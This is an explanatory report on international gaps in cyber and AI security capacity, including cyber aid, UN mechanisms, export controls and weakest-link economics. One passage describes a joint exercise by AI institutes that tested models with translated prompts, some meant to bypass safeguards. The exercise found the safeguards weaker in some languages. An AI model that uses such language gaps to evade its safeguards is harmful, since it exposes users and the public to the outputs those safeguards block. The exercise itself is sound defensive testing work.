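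Independence is difficult because the people who understand the most advanced models have usually worked for the companies that make them. A government that refuses to hire them will have weaker testers, as may have happened at the American centre when it lost Burns. Moves from public bodies to these companies also cause problems. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a British public research funder, took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information.

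Money can create a similar dependence. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public funds and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The lab's task is to detect biological threats, and a different body tests the companies' models, but a ministry whose laboratory relies on a company's gifts still has a reason to avoid conflict with that company. OpenAI has also urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may be sincere, since developers benefit from competent testing, but public funding leaves less doubt about an institution's independence.

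### Leaving expertise in industry and universities

Some people prefer to leave most of this knowledge outside government. Companies pay more, own the computers and build the systems, so their engineers learn of new weaknesses first. Specialists who move to a ministry may fall behind within a couple of years because they no longer do the work they are judging. Universities train new specialists, and their researchers are freer than civil servants to publish awkward results. A small country could spend its whole science budget on an AI institute and still have less expertise than one large developer.

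NIST's encryption competition shows how outsiders can help test designs. Anthropic's researchers found a weakness in HAWK, one of the designs, that NIST's own staff had not found. Hiring enough government cryptographers to test every design would have been wasteful and probably impossible.

But the case is weaker for AI models than for encryption. NIST's candidate algorithms were public, so anyone could test them, while an AI developer can keep an unreleased model to itself. In Britain, independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith". A university team that relies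 on a developer for access and grants may also hesitate to publish a damaging result.

Even in the encryption competition, NIST needed its own cryptographers to set the rules, weigh conflicting advice and decide which designs to trust. Governments also need officials who can understand classified warnings, such as those about encryption in December 2026, without consulting the whole profession. The number of specialists a government needs depends on the job. A country that mainly buys AI systems could manage with a small team that reads other institutes' results critically and knows which academics to consult. One that wants to test models before their release needs permanent staff, its own computing budget and a secure place to work.

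## How gaps in capacity between countries can raise risks for all

Many countries have nobody who could test an AI model, and some have nobody to call when hackers break into a power station. Their own citizens suffer most of the harm. Diplomats at the United Nations often argue that these gaps also endanger every other country, including the best prepared. The evidence is strong for some dangers, such as epidemics, and weak for others.

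### How wide the gaps are

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, scores countries on their cybersecurity laws, technical teams, national organisation, training and cooperation. The latest edition, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 194 countries and places 46 in the highest of five tiers and 105 in the third and fourth. It found that 55 countries had no national team for responding to computer incidents. Many countries in the middle tiers lack staff, equipment and lasting funds.

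By this measure, the gap has been narrowing. Only 30 countries would have reached the top tier in the previous edition, and ITU reports that Africa has advanced the most since 2021. But ITU records whether a cybersecurity measure exists without judging its quality, so a response team with only two part-time staff would still count. The data also date from 2023 and 2024. According to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), the next edition is due in late 2027.

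The gap in AI computing power is much wider and still growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving roughly 18 per cent for all other countries combined. According to Epoch AI's yearly figures, reported in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share was between 60 and 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

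*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems remotely. A researcher in Nairobi may therefore be using a machine in Texas, but she can do so only as long as its owner and the American government allow it.

### Attacks that pass through a third country

In February 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent orders to transfer almost $1 billion from the reserves it held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the transfers failed, but $81 million reached a bank in Manila and was laundered through casinos, which the Philippines' money-laundering law did not then cover. American prosecutors later blamed North Korea. Reuters reported that the Bangladeshi bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost $10. The hackers did not have to break into the New York bank, because they could send it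 instructions from a trusted customer.

Attackers can also take over large numbers of devices and use them against targets in other countries. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and home routers, to cut off access to major American websites. Many of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, and their owners had usually left the factory password unchanged.

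Epidemics provide the clearest evidence because we can compare outcomes across countries. Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, but laboratories identified it only in March 2014. The virus eventually infected more than 28,000 people, and a few cases reached Europe and the United States. In July 2014 a sick traveller brought it to Lagos, a far larger city than any in Guinea. Nigeria already had an emergency centre and trained contact tracers for its polio campaign, and it stopped the outbreak at 20 cases.

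China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of AI chips past American export controls.

A poorly defended country is not always useful to an attacker, though. Criminals often rent servers in rich countries, where connections are fast and traffic looks less suspicious. Countries with few computers online also give attackers few to hijack. ITU found many countries that are better connected than average but lack basic cybersecurity measures. These countries are probably more useful to attackers than the poorest ones.

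### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

How much one country's weakness matters to the others depends on the kind of protection they share. Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits once it exists, whether or not they helped to pay for it. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. If *x₁* to *xₙ* are the contributions of *n* countries, the protection *X* that they all enjoy can be:

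- **Total effort:** *X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ*
- **Best effort** (Hirshleifer's "best shot")**:** *X* = the largest of the contributions
- **Weakest link:** *X* = the smallest of the contributions

Suppose three countries have protection levels of 9, 8 and 2, and a donor can pay for three more units.

| | Levels | Total effort | Best effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9, 8, 2 | 19 | 9 | 2 |
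| Three units to the strongest | 12, 8, 2 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Three units to the weakest | 9, 8, 5 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

If protection depends on the total effort of all countries, it makes no difference which country gets the money. If it depends on the best single effort, the money should go to the strongest country. If it depends on the weakest country's effort, giving the strongest country three more units of capacity leaves everyone's protection at 2, while giving them to the weakest raises it to 5.

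Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem. Smallpox threatened every country until health workers stopped it in the last one, Somalia, in 1977. Guarding the materials for nuclear weapons is close to a weakest-link problem, since a terrorist group needs only one badly guarded store. Designing a vaccine and finding a flaw in a proposed encryption standard are best-effort problems, because one successful team is enough for everybody. Detecting nuclear tests depends mostly on total effort, because each station in the monitoring network adds some accuracy.

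Most security problems fall between Hirshleifer's two new rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats those rules as extremes and studies the cases in between. In a "weaker-link" case, the lowest contribution counts most, but the others still count. Cyber defence looks like a weaker-link case. The British health service is safer if Bangladesh's banks are harder to break into, but it gains far more from updating its own software.

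Hirshleifer argued that countries are least tempted to leave the work of providing a shared good to others when it is a weakest-link good, because a country that shirks lowers its own protection at once. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-effort rule.

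When shared security depends on the weakest country, it improves only if that country is able to do more. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian modelled computer systems whose members face different costs. He found that in a weakest-link system, where reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability for all. As members with varied costs join, such a system becomes less reliable, while one that depends on everyone's total effort becomes more reliable.

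The weakest member of a group may stop adding to shared protection too early. Suppose the first unit of protection is worth 9 to each of three countries, the second 8, the third 7 and so on. Each unit costs two of the countries 1 each, but costs the third 4 because it has to bring in specialists from abroad. The third country stops at six units, since the seventh would be worth only 3 to it. The other two stop there too, because they would gain nothing by going further alone. Yet if all three added two more units, the total cost would be 12 and the total value 15. If the two richer countries each paid the third 2 towards the cost of its extra units, all three would be better off by 1.

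### Cheap attacks and expensive defences

A means of attack can spread faster than the defence against it, as drones have. Most published estimates put the price of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds, between $20,000 and $50,000. A Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile, which can shoot one down, costs the US Army about $4 million. At $35,000 each, 100 drones cost $3.5 million, and firing one missile at each would cost about $400 million.

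Supply is an even tighter limit than money. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of these missiles in all of 2025, while Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 Russian long-range drones and decoys in July alone.

Defence is less hopeless than the price comparison makes it look. A defender should compare the missile's price with the damage it prevents, and a $35,000 drone that destroys a power station does far more than $35,000 in damage. Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones, which are cheaper than missiles at a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and one in three hits, stopping 100 attacking drones costs about $900,000, which is less than those drones cost.

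Interceptor drones need radars or microphones across the country, software to combine the signals, and trained pilots on duty every night. Ukraine built all of this during years of war. An armed group can buy attack drones and learn to launch them in far less time, and a poor state facing that group may have neither air-defence missiles nor a network to support interceptor drones.

The damage from one state's weak capacity can spread well beyond its borders. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. The International Monetary Fund found that trade through the Suez Canal in the first two months of 2024 was half what it had been a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI, maritime security key priorities for 2028-29 UNSC bid* reports that India's ambassador told a Security Council debate in October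 2026 that attacks on shipping hit developing countries hardest, through higher costs. Yemen's weakness allowed the Houthis to fire from its coast. But much of their technology came from Iran, a far more capable state, so a stronger Yemeni government would have removed only part of the danger.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI has made some cyberattacks cheaper in much the same way. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre found that their methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new. It thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of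 the attacks.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*. That is at least seven times the daily rate in spring. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but have not said how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

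These reports support the idea that cheap attacks spread quickly. They don't show that attackers came through poorly defended countries, because none of the three agencies has published the routes the attacks took. The attacks reached Britain and Japan even though both are in ITU's top tier. If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks in Britain, the most important gap there was between careful and careless organisations.

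Japan could report a sudden rise in breaches because companies there report them to a regulator. Poorer countries may have suffered as many or more without anyone counting them. A country with no such regulator and no response team would have no figures to publish, and its neighbours would learn of an intrusion only when it reached them.

### States that fall behind a rival

A state that sees a rival pulling ahead may arm in response, and the rival may then arm further, even if neither wants a war. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. A weaker side that cannot match the stronger side's army may also choose weapons that are more dangerous for everyone.

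Pakistan is a common example. India has a much larger army, and in 2011 Pakistan tested Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that can carry a small nuclear warhead. Pakistani officials presented it as an answer to a quick Indian invasion. Such a weapon is useful only near the front, where commanders might have to fire it early or lose it. AI could create a similar fear of losing weapons. A nuclear power that believed its rival's AI could find its hidden missile launchers might keep the missiles ready to fire at a few minutes' notice, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

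A gap in capacity raises risks in this way only when the countries are also rivals. India and Pakistan had fought several wars before Pakistan developed Nasr, its short-range nuclear-capable missile. Chad is further behind the United States in AI than Pakistan has ever been behind India in any technology, but it has no reason to arm itself in response. Most states that fall behind find an ally, buy what they can or accept the gap.

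Some scholars expect narrowing a gap to be more dangerous than leaving it wide. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that war between great powers is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches the strength of the leading state. If he was right, a wide gap between rivals can keep the peace, because the weaker side knows it would lose. Historians disagree about how many wars fit his pattern, which is a good reason to treat a gap between two hostile powers separately from the lack of laboratories in poor countries.

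### Promises that a state cannot keep

In 2015 UN members endorsed voluntary rules for behaviour in cyberspace. Under these rules, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should respond when another state asks for help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals in one country from a server in another. Officials in the first country ask the second to take the server offline, but if the second country has no response team, nobody there can find the server.

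The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) counted 166 countries with international cybersecurity agreements and 139 with a national team to respond to cyber incidents, so at least 27 have signed agreements but have no such team. To the victim of a cyberattack, a government that can't find the server used in it looks much like one that is protecting the attackers. That confusion is dangerous in a crisis, when the victim is deciding whether to retaliate.

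A state without experts also struggles to check whether others keep their promises, and has to rely on the word of an ally or of the accused. International inspectors can make up for much of this. A small country can learn about a North Korean nuclear test without seismologists of its own, because the test ban organisation sends its data to all members. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so each member has to judge an accusation with whatever knowledge it has.

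### Dependence on a few suppliers

Nearly every country depends on a small group of companies for advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of that computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

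With so few suppliers, one fault can hit many countries at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft, and stopped flights and hospital appointments on several continents. A supplier's government can also cut customers off, as the United States did in 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

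Rich countries also depend on a few suppliers. The United States relies on TSMC for chips, and a war over Taiwan would interrupt everyone's supply. Concentration also has a security advantage, since CrowdStrike could send a fix to all its customers within hours. With hundreds of small suppliers, failures would be smaller but more frequent, and some suppliers would never fix them.

### The Security Council debate of 24 November 2026

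Latvia, the Security Council's president for November, made technology and conflict the subject of its main debate. Representatives of 85 states and six international organisations took part, according to Huế Ngày Nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned of an uncontrolled AI race driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. He said developing countries had had little influence over technologies that would shape their societies. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that the world "cannot allow an AI divide to instigate other types of divides".

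He had been more specific in July, when he told a UN meeting that a third of humanity was still offline and that the inequality could extend to security (UN News, 2026). He did not explain in either speech how a lack of computing power would lead to violence. Of the routes described so far, dependence on foreign suppliers fits his argument best, because he wants countries to share computing power, and more of it would have done little for Guinea in 2014.

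Since March 2026, the Council has had a detailed study of whether it is equipped for such questions, *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the independent research group Security Council Report. An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, drawn from the Council's members, first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In the same week, about 100 countries, roughly half the UN's membership, failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The talks work by consensus, so better technical advice alone would not have given them a treaty.

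### The dispute over export controls

In the November debate, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, criticised one cause of the gaps. He called on the Council to address "technology denial" and the use of export controls and licences for "strategic one-upmanship", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). He also did not want developing countries treated as mere consumers of AI. India is campaigning for a Council seat in 2028–29, with AI as one of its priorities.

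India's objection has a long history. In the 1950s, Canada sold India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted nuclear sales. Indian officials saw the group as a club that held back a developing country, while the exporters saw the test as proof that a buyer can turn peaceful technology into a weapon.

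The exporters make a similar case about AI chips. When the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, it argued that advanced chips would help China build better weapons, speed up its military decisions and abuse human rights. The same data-centre chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and the seller cannot see which. The exporters therefore consider it easier to refuse a sale than to police how the chips are used.

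Export controls on AI chips have slowed China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But smugglers have evaded the controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's AI computing power.

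They have also given China a reason to make its own chips. According to figures from the research firm IDC, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Nvidia's sales to China fell by 44 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 chips to 572,000. China has added to this shift by banning imports of some Nvidia chips, as Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* reports. As China makes more of its own chips, Washington has less leverage from threatening to withhold them.

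In November 2026 the United States went further and restricted China's use of data centres in other countries. Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground* that a summit that month ended without extending the trade truce that expires in January. He expects both sides to look for weaknesses in each other's supplies, from chipmaking tools to rare earth minerals. This looks like an example of the security dilemma, though the two powers were rivals before the controls began.

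India's complaint about export controls is strongest where they apply to countries that threaten nobody. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, including India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. But controls on the most powerful chips do little to explain the gaps in capacity that ITU measured, because a national response team needs analysts, ordinary computers and lasting funding, none of which exporters are withholding.

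### Dangers that come from capable states

Some of the worst incidents began in countries with plenty of capacity. In June 2017 Russia's military intelligence service attacked Ukraine with the NotPetya malware, which used a technique that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. The malware spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate. In 1979 the Soviet Union had some of the world's best-equipped biological laboratories and had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, but one of its laboratories leaked anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

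Better defences would have limited the damage from NotPetya, since a fix for the main flaw had been available for three months. But raising countries' minimum capacity would not have prevented the attack, which a strong state chose to launch. If all states were equally capable, more governments could make that choice.

The spread of technical skill can also create danger. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan learned about uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and that knowledge brought several countries closer to a nuclear weapon. He took the designs home for Pakistan's bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of Libya's parts came from a factory in Malaysia whose managers said they did not know what the parts were for.

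The risk depends heavily on what people learn. A technician who learns to identify anthrax in samples already killed with a chemical can help her neighbours in any outbreak, but has learned little that would help her start one. If the same course also teaches her to grow anthrax in quantity, it may produce both a good laboratory and one more person who could supply an attacker. With software that finds flaws in networks, it is harder to separate defensive skills from offensive ones, because defenders and intruders run much the same search.

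## Helping other countries build capacity and pooling what is shared

A government that wants to help another country defend its networks has to decide what to teach and how much to spend. Help can range from emailing a warning to running a laboratory for twenty countries, which requires an agreement, a building and annual funding. Each form of help suits a different problem, so the more demanding ones are not always better.

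### Five forms of help

Sharing information requires less of the giver than any other kind of help. A national cyber centre that has analysed a new piece of malware can send its findings to fifty countries with little more effort than sending them to one. This works if the recipients have competent staff who have not yet seen the threat, but not if nobody can act on the findings, as in the 55 countries that ITU found had no national response team. Intelligence agencies may also remove so much detail to protect their sources that the warning is of little use.

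Training suits a team that exists but lacks a skill, such as recovering evidence from an infected computer. Suppose a course costs $10,000 a person and a donor pays for ten people. If a quarter of them leave each year for better-paid jobs, about four will remain after three years. To keep ten trained people in post, the donor would have to train two or three replacements a year, for about $25,000 annually. That is cheap, but it has no end date, and donors often pay for short projects. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records that the Philippines, in a debate on cyber aid, asked for help that builds lasting institutions instead of one-time assistance.

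Donated equipment helps skilled people who lack tools, but it also has to be maintained. If a donor buys a $2 million system for monitoring government networks, and licences and upkeep cost 15 per cent of that a year, the recipient has to find $300,000 a year once the donor stops paying. Without that money, the system will soon fail to detect new malware. A ministry with equipment from three donors may also need three maintenance contracts and staff with three sets of skills.

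Long-term advisers are useful where a country has almost no institution to train or equip. An adviser may spend two years in a ministry helping to draft a law, recruit analysts and handle real attacks. A specialist abroad can cost $300,000 a year with housing and security, and few governments have many to spare. Some advisers end up doing the work themselves, so the ministry performs well only until they leave. Mentoring from a distance costs less. The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the final report of a four-year working group on cyber security, includes a proposal by states to use such mentoring as a longer-term supplement to training.

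A shared service demands the most of its members, because they have to keep it going indefinitely. One example is the test ban monitoring network run by the CTBTO, whose budget freeze extends to 2027. A looser arrangement exists for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. Governments nominate experts and laboratories to a UN roster, and the experts train together. According to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), courses in autumn 2025 covered biological crime scenes and the transport of infectious samples. In 2013 the secretary-general used this mechanism to send a team to Syria, which confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. A roster costs much less than a standing inspectorate, but its experts have other jobs and may not be free when the UN needs them.

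Any of these forms can fail if it reflects the donor's priorities. A donor worried about ransomware may offer a course on it to a country that has not yet listed which networks its hospitals use. In 2021 UN members agreed that cyber aid should be based on needs, politically neutral and without conditions. Makumane and Martynova (2026) found in *Capacity-building* that states had endorsed these principles without agreeing on what they meant. Some governments read "without conditions" as a ban on political demands. Others thought it also barred donors from requiring recipients to follow the UN's own rules for behaviour in cyberspace.

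### A directory of people to call

The UN's main practical achievement in this field is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces the idea to 2013. A group of government experts proposed a directory in 2015, states agreed to create one in 2022, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024, when 92 countries had named a contact. The number reached 116 by February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), and later passed 120, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*. The UN has 193 members, so roughly 70 had still not named a contact.

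Countries can name both diplomatic and technical contacts in the directory. If an attack on a country's hospitals comes from a server abroad, an official can look up the right person in the other government and ask for help. States agreed that technical requests should be factual. They are still discussing a standard form for messages, which would be optional so that it does not delay urgent requests. The European Union considers the directory particularly useful where two countries have no other channel of communication, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

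Lists like this go out of date as officials change jobs. UNIDIR (2023) found that only a few of those who run them tested whether anybody replied, and advised them to ask for new details regularly. The UN's disarmament office now runs a "ping" test every six months, in which it emails the contacts and asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. In March 2025 it also helped to run four days of simulations in which officials practised the diplomatic and technical roles.

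The ping test shows only that somebody reads the mailbox, not whether that person could find the server or has the authority to switch it off. And 24 hours is a long time during an attack. Even so, the directory costs little and gives a government a contact to start with.

### The permanent UN mechanism

The day after the launch, the UN held its first global round table on cyber capacity-building. Officials and experts from more than 50 countries attended. Makumane and Martynova credit the round table with drawing ministers' attention to the subject, but there was too little time to match countries that needed help with those offering it. States have since agreed to hold such meetings regularly.

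They also agreed to build an online portal, after a long dispute over its purpose. India and Brazil wanted one place where a country could find help, because a small ministry has no staff to search dozens of separate programmes. The United States, Britain and others replied that other platforms already listed thousands of projects and documents. As a compromise, the portal will begin as a website for the UN's own meetings and may later gain a catalogue of courses and other functions.

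The case for relying on existing platforms has since weakened. One of the best known is the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which brings together governments, companies and charities. In January 2026 the United States, which had argued against duplicating such platforms, announced that it would leave the forum.

States did not agree to create a UN fund. The African Group and several other developing countries wanted one so that they would not depend on individual donors. The United States, the European Union and Canada doubted that it would add enough to existing schemes to justify the overhead while the UN was short of money. Russia objected to company donations, which Nigeria and Mexico favoured. The working group's final report only asked states to continue the discussion. In March 2026 many developing countries were still urging the UN to start the fund, according to Digital Watch's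 *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, but in July Zimbabwe welcomed it as if it were already operating.

There is now a permanent forum for such arguments. The working group ended in July 2025, and its successor, the Global Mechanism, began in March 2026. According to interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, it works in five-year cycles and has two specialised groups, one for capacity-building. The two groups share one scheduled week of meetings a year. Decisions require consensus, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that the first session ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead the groups.

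The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session in July, and its specialised groups were due to meet in December. Russia proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Thailand wanted the capacity-building group to prioritise AI-enabled threats and the move to new encryption. As a permanent forum, the Mechanism can follow up such requests for years, which a temporary working group could not do. But it is a negotiating forum, and individual governments still pay for most of the help.

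### Whether cyber aid has worked

Donors usually report how many people they have trained. Saudi Arabia, for example, told the July session that participants from more than 67 countries had completed its programme for women in cyber security. Such figures do not show whether those countries have become better at responding to attacks. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that the State Department had never comprehensively evaluated the help it gives other countries to fight cybercrime. Experts it consulted said that difficulty keeping trained staff was one of the main obstacles.

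Costa Rica's experience suggests that help with planning is not enough. The country already had a national response team and a cyber strategy, written with support from the Organization of American States. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked its government, shutting down tax and customs systems for weeks, and in May the president declared a national emergency. The next year the United States promised $25 million, partly for a centre to monitor government networks. The money might have limited the damage had it come before the attack.

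The evidence from Ukraine is more encouraging. Russian hackers cut off electricity there in 2015 and 2016. From 2020 the American aid agency USAID ran a $38 million cybersecurity programme that placed specialists with ministries and power companies. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, a US military team searched Ukrainian networks for intruders. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders, working with two technology companies, caught malware designed to black out a region of about two million people.

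Foreign aid's contribution to this success is hard to measure, because Ukraine also had eight years of practice under attack and received a great deal of free help from companies. The improvement had limits, and Russian hackers still caused a power cut that October. The support was not secure either, since the US government closed USAID in 2025. Ten donor countries had raised more than €200 million for Ukraine's civilian cyber defence through the Tallinn Mechanism by the end of 2024, but few countries at peace can expect help on that scale.

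On current evidence, several kinds of help sustained over years can probably improve a determined country's defences. The evidence for one-off training courses is much weaker. Donors could learn more by starting the same programme in some countries a year before others and comparing how quickly each country contains its next attack.

### Money and institutions for AI

International help with AI is newer, and much of it is still only planned. The General Assembly asked for ideas on how to pay for it, and the secretary-general replied with a report on voluntary financing. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists that report among the UN's main steps on AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He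 set a target of $3 billion, but governments had not promised that amount.

If 130 developing countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get a one-time payment of about $23 million. That would fund an institute like Britain's AI Security Institute for three or four months. It would go much further if spent on training officials and renting computers, or on regional centres that several countries share.

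The New Delhi summit also produced a declaration, which more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed, including the United States and China. It supports wider access to AI and a shared collection of tools for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The broad endorsement is useful because a country can cite the declaration when asking either Washington or Beijing for help, but agreement was easier because the text is voluntary and obliges nobody to pay.

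China has gone further in creating an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and is meant to promote cooperation on AI and make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South's call, and that Guterres called it a "natural development" of earlier Chinese proposals.

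The signed agreement gives WAICO founding members and a seat. Xinhua's account of it mentions no budget, staff or opening date, so it is too early to say what the organisation will be able to do. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Shared among 130 countries, that is about 38 places each. The offer is definite, but its value depends on whether the places are in short seminars or in courses long enough to teach people to test a model.

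### Testing AI models together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already does practical work. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its current name a year later. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members' institutes do the work and pay for it, so the network needs no large central fund.

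One of its joint exercises, led by Singapore, examined whether AI models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Institutes from all ten members except the United States took part. They tested two models that anyone can download, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both judged the answers.

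The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's agreement with the human reviewers also varied by language. An institute that tested only in English would have missed both problems. This supports pooling, because native speakers found weaknesses that would have been expensive for any one institute to look for alone. A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks.

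The network has only one founding member in Africa and none in Latin America. Other countries can read what it publishes but do not get its early access to unreleased models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want evaluation tools, methods and case studies made available to many more countries. That would be fairly cheap, though a ministry would still need someone to run the tests and interpret the results.

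### Shared services or national teams

The argument for sharing is strongest when a capability is expensive and each country seldom needs it. Suppose ten small countries each have a 10 per cent chance in any week of an attack that needs a specialist team for that week, and a team costs $1 million a year. If each country keeps its own team, together they pay $10 million a year, and each team is idle nine weeks in ten on average. If attacks in different countries are independent, the countries could share far fewer teams.

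| Shared teams | Yearly cost | Weeks with too few teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 26% |
| 2 | $2 million | 7% |
| 3 | $3 million | 1.3% |
| 4 | $4 million | 0.2% |

Three teams would cost 70 per cent less than ten and would be too few in only about two weeks every three years. They would probably also be better, because each would learn from about 17 attacks a year instead of five.

The saving disappears if the countries are attacked at the same time. Malware that spreads through all ten countries in the same week would leave seven waiting, so they would have to agree beforehand on who gets help first. Each country also needs some staff of its own, because a visiting team has to ask someone which computers matter and who may switch them off.

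Relying on a service that another country funds is a risk even when the service works well. Defenders around the world identify software flaws by their numbers in a list called CVE, which an American non-profit, MITRE, runs with US government money. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. The government extended it at the last moment, but countries that had never paid for the list had no say in whether it survived. If several governments had funded the list together, no single one could have put it at risk by letting a contract expire.

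Trust can be harder to secure than funding. A team that enters a country's networks to remove an intruder also learns how those networks work, and some governments fear that donors will use such access for political ends. Rival countries may also dismiss each other's findings about an AI model. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reduces this problem by sending samples to at least two laboratories in different countries. AI institutes could similarly have testers from rival countries repeat the most important tests.

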